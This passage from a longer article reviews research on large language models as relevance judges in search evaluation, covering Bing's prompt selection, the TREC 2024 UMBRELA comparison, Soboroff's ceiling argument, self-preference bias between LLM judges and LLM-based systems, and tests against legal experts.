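Most of these studies can't show whether other judges can replace the searcher, because the original judges were not the searchers either. The Deep Learning queries, for example, came from Bing's logs. Of the studies here that ranked systems, only the one by Sakai and colleagues had topic authors judge their own real questions, and its results ranged from poor to fairly good depending on the bronze group. Sakai and colleagues also describe a 2013 Google study in which people who had posed a query were more reliable than others at choosing the better of two results pages.

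How close the systems are in performance has a clearer effect on whether their order changes. The National Archives' engines were so far apart that their order stayed the same even though the crowd's judgments halved the gap. The 2010 Web track runs were close together, and their order changed a great deal.

It also matters whether the judges' error rates differ between systems. If bronze judges have the same error rates for every system, the formula from the eBay study implies that they shrink every gap in precision by the same factor, r + s − 1. If that factor is positive, the order of the systems stays the same on average, but small gaps become harder to detect.

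If judges' error rates differ between systems, the errors can change the systems' ranking. In the re-judged 2007 sample, bronze judges accepted 45 percent of the relevant pages from the Chinese Academy of Sciences run but only 28 percent of those from the York run, while accepting 18 and 19 percent of the irrelevant pages, respectively. If half of each run's results were truly relevant, the bronze judges would give the Chinese Academy of Sciences run a precision of 0.31 and the York run 0.24. The samples were small, so the true difference in error rates may be smaller.

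## Large language models as judges

Paul Thomas and Nick Craswell, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, later helped to describe how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses a large language model (LLM) as a judge. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman et al., 2024) cites the 2008 paper for the ideas that gold labels come from the person who had the question and that errors in single labels can cancel out when researchers average the labels into a system's score.

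Thomas and colleagues note that averaging judges' labels does not help when the judges share a misunderstanding, for example if they don't realise that some people type a query only to reach a particular website. Bing therefore collects a small set of gold labels, tries many prompts, and keeps the model and prompt that agree best with the gold labels. That LLM judge then labels everything else.

### Choosing a prompt with gold labels

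Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the method on the collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track. The assessors count as gold judges because they wrote the topics, although they invented them for the evaluation. The researchers sampled 1,000 documents from each of three relevance grades and had an in-house version of GPT-4 label them. Their prompt had five optional parts, which gave 32 versions. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

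Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 depending on the prompt. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate several judges lowered kappa by 0.13. The researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa still varied from 0.50 to 0.72. For comparison, they calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an older TREC study.

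The sample makes the model look more reliable than it would be on a whole collection. The TREC assessors had also judged relevant 94 percent of the documents that the model judged relevant with the best prompt. But two-thirds of the sampled documents were relevant, compared with under 6 percent of all the judged documents. The published figures imply that the model accepted about 79 percent of the relevant documents and 10 percent of the others. If those rates held for all the judged documents, the assessors would have rejected about two-thirds of what the model accepted.

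Agreement was higher on the ranking of systems. Across 110 runs, tau between the human and LLM rankings was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the measure, so the two rankings ordered 7 to 12 percent of pairs differently. Thomas and colleagues treat the 0.94 that Voorhees found between human judges as a rough upper limit.

At Bing, the gold labels came from employees, contractors and members of the public who rated results for their own searches. They yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. Thomas and colleagues compared four kinds of judge by how well they predicted those preferences:

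| Judges | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

These figures date from the GPT-4 period and depend on Bing's contracts, training and private prompts. The table has no margins of error, so GPT-4's small lead over employees may not mean much. The cost difference is much clearer, since GPT-4 was 160 times cheaper than employees. Bing still has trained assessors re-label a sample every week. When the rate of disagreement between the assessors and the model changes a lot, investigators side with the model about as often as with the assessors.

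### The TREC 2024 comparison

Bing's prompts and model were private, so *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source version of the method. TREC tried it that year in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the retrieval step. Craswell and Ian Soboroff co-wrote both this study and the 2008 paper.

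The track's organisers took its 301 topics from recent Bing searches so that no LLM could have seen relevance judgments for them in training. NIST's assessors picked topics that interested them and judged 27 entirely by hand. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, judged the same passages. When 77 runs were ranked by nDCG@20 under each of the two sets of judgments, tau between the rankings was 0.89. It averaged 0.55 on single topics and 0.77 on random sets of nine, so much of the agreement came from averaging scores over topics. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace fully manual ones for scoring runs.

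They also tried two mixed arrangements. In one, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had accepted, and in the other they saw its grades as well. Neither seemed to bring the rankings closer to those from manual judging. This is weak evidence against combining people and LLMs, because the assessors judged different topics under each arrangement.

UMBRELA was usually more lenient than the assessors. For a question about the Roman general Marius, it gave the top grade to a passage of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor rejected it. The assessors hadn't written the topics, so nobody could ask the person who typed the query which judgment was right. Only one assessor judged each topic, so the study can't show whether another person would have come closer to that assessor's ranking than UMBRELA did.

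In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed the conclusion. Researchers often reuse a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so agreement near the top matters most. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the two sets of judgments ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. The system that UMBRELA placed first came fifth under human judgments. Clarke and Dietz acknowledged that some of this could be noise, because the assessors had judged only 27 queries by hand.

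These systems have such similar scores that any change of judge would probably reorder some of them, so we can't tell from the drop to 0.51 how much of the disagreement is specific to LLMs.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its own results. This improved the systems' scores under human judgments, so developers have good reason to do it. But tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings of the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments. The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems reordered their results using exactly the labels that were later used to score them. In the real track, one team had built a run to exploit automatic scoring, and it ranked much higher under UMBRELA than under human judgments.

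### Soboroff's ceiling

Although Soboroff co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, he argues against LLM judgments in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, a 2024 talk that became a journal article in 2025. He writes in a personal capacity and not for NIST. His argument has three steps:

1. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a judge. Scoring a system means comparing one set of predictions with another and declaring the judge's set to be the truth.
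2. A system gets a perfect score only if it agrees with that answer key. If it finds a relevant document that the key wrongly rejects, it loses credit.
3. An answer key from an LLM therefore makes that LLM's performance the highest that anyone can measure. A better model would look worse wherever it corrected the old one's mistakes.

Soboroff cites Voorhees's 1998 paper on disagreement between judges, but not the 2008 paper. He accepts that human answer keys also impose a ceiling, since assessors make mistakes and another person with the same need would judge differently. He prefers human answer keys because search systems are meant to match human performance.

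A ceiling does not by itself put systems in the wrong order. The order changes only when the answer key's errors favour the weaker system by more than the true gap between the two. In a hypothetical example, a new system returns ten relevant results and an old one returns six relevant and four irrelevant results, so the true gap in precision is 0.4. If the key wrongly rejects three results that only the new system found, the new system's precision falls from 1.0 to 0.7, which still beats the old system's 0.6. If the key also wrongly accepts two of the old system's irrelevant results, the old system wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

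Such errors are likely if the old system uses the same LLM as the judge, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. A human assessor's mistakes are less likely to match those of a particular system, unless its developers trained it on that assessor's judgments.

Soboroff also argues that if a model were a good judge, people would use it as the search system. But a judge can spend much longer on each document than a search engine, so researchers could use a large, slow model to score small, fast ones. Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to remove this difference.

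Soboroff accepts several uses of LLMs. A model could produce the answer key if it had information that the systems lacked, such as human judgments on the same topics. It could also check an assessor's work for mistakes, help with user studies or produce rough training data. He describes the Bing labels as no better than those of a trained team, although GPT-4 scores slightly higher than both employees and the best crowd workers in the Bing table.

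### Do LLM judges favour LLM systems?

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin tested whether judges and systems share errors. They used TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections and had seven LLM-based systems reorder the same keyword search results. They also built "oracle" rankings from the human labels, one in perfect order and the others with deliberate errors.

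On the 2019 collection, the perfect oracle scored an nDCG@10 of 0.89 with human labels, and the best LLM-based system scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle scored 0.86 and all seven LLM-based systems scored higher, between 0.88 and 0.95. Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards LLM-based systems.

However, the oracle had an unfair advantage under the human labels because Balog and colleagues had built it from them. When Parry and colleagues scored a second group of people on the same collection, that group reached only 0.81. Some of the oracle's lead therefore reflects the original assessors' personal judgment. The experiment shows that LLM judges and LLM-based systems assess relevance similarly, but measuring how far those assessments are wrong would require new human judgments.

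One pair of systems provides weak evidence that LLM judges favour systems built on models from their own family. On the 2020 collection, a system using Google's older FLAN-UL2 model scored 0.718 under human labels and one using Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.699, not a significant difference. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the order reversed, with scores of 0.917 and 0.933, and the difference was significant. Balog and colleagues found no such preference for AI-written text, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores barely changed when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents.

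Peter Bailey and Craswell, the first two authors of the 2008 paper, joined Clarke, Dietz and others in setting out precautions. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, list 14 ways in which LLM judges can mislead researchers. They would allow LLM judgments in research papers under three conditions:

- Researchers have recently checked the LLM judge against real users' judgments and also report other measures.
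- They can show that the judge has not influenced the systems it scores.
- They have measured its likely biases and dealt with them.

To meet the second condition, Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model for judging, or letting several models vote and leaving out any related to the system being scored. They warn that a reserved model may still share biases with the systems, because different LLMs learn from overlapping text. They also suggest hiding the judge's identity and prompt from developers, which would make cheating harder but also make the scores harder to reproduce. Where people check LLM labels, organisers could plant wrong labels to see whether the checkers are paying attention.

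### Learning from one judge, and tests against experts

Training a judge on a person's judgments is one way to give it more information than the systems have. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate small model for each topic on 64 to 256 judgments by one assessor. Each model learned what that assessor counted as relevant and then labelled the remaining documents. This approach is close to the exception Soboroff allows.

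On the 2020 Deep Learning collection, these models agreed with the assessors at 0.81 to 0.88 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Five prompted LLMs, including open models from late 2025, reached only 0.32 to 0.58. Showing the LLMs eight judged examples from the topic did not consistently improve their agreement.

The trained models' advantage was smaller when systems were ranked by their first ten results. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.84 to 0.89 for the trained models and at most 0.85 for the LLMs, and the difference was not always statistically significant. The trained models also can't be used to start a new collection, because somebody must first judge documents for every topic.

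In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges in a specialist field and, unlike the TREC 2024 study, included several human judges. They built a legal collection from the rules and regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, with 46 queries based on frequent searches. Four of the court's auditors independently judged 812 query-document pairs. The auditors knew the documents well but had not made the original searches, so they resemble silver judges.

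Three LLMs, each with two prompts, were more lenient than the auditors, and their agreement with the auditors (kappa) was only 0.32 to 0.53. Even so, the LLMs' and auditors' judgments often produced very similar rankings of 15 systems by nDCG@10, with a tau above 0.90, although the margins of error sometimes extended below 0.90. The LLM judges were less reliable for precision and recall (the share of relevant documents that a system finds).

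In many cases, the LLM ranking was closer to the auditors' combined ranking than a single auditor's was, even though each auditor had the advantage of contributing judgments to the combined set. But the study used judgments of only 20 documents per query and compared few systems, so it provides little evidence on whether LLM judgments can distinguish very similar systems.

LLM judges can still struggle with general topics. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked LLMs to highlight the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles and compared them with passages that people had highlighted. The LLMs did poorly when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Some accepted too many articles, while larger and newer models accepted too few. Leniency therefore varies between models, and a correction that works for one could make another worse. Saha and colleagues concluded that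 LLMs can greatly reduce human assessors' work but cannot replace them.

### Gold, silver or bronze?

On the 2008 scale, an LLM that labels documents for someone else's topic is not a gold judge, however accurate it is. Dietz and colleagues describe an unusual case at the design company Canva, where an LLM invents a document and then writes the queries a person might use to find it again. The correct result for each query is therefore known from the start, but no real person has the information need, and Canva goes on to test changes with real users.

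The results from Bing and Brazil suggest that an LLM can do about as well as a silver judge on task expertise. Thomas and colleagues rate LLM labels at Bing as more accurate than both silver and crowd labels, measured against gold labels. They also call web search an easy case, because LLMs learn from web text and the documents contain the knowledge needed to judge them. They had not tested private collections.

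The 2007 CSIRO task was harder for an LLM, which could make the same mistakes as a bronze judge if it lacked the science communicators' inside knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from older, weaker models. A newer model may misread fewer documents, but it still can't know what a searcher wanted if neither the query nor the prompt contains that information.

The three classes also don't account for whether a judge is independent of the systems being evaluated. The bronze judges of 2007 had a stake in the results, but many people shared the work, so their biases could partly cancel out. A single LLM judge applies the same biases to every topic, including any preference for systems built on a similar model.
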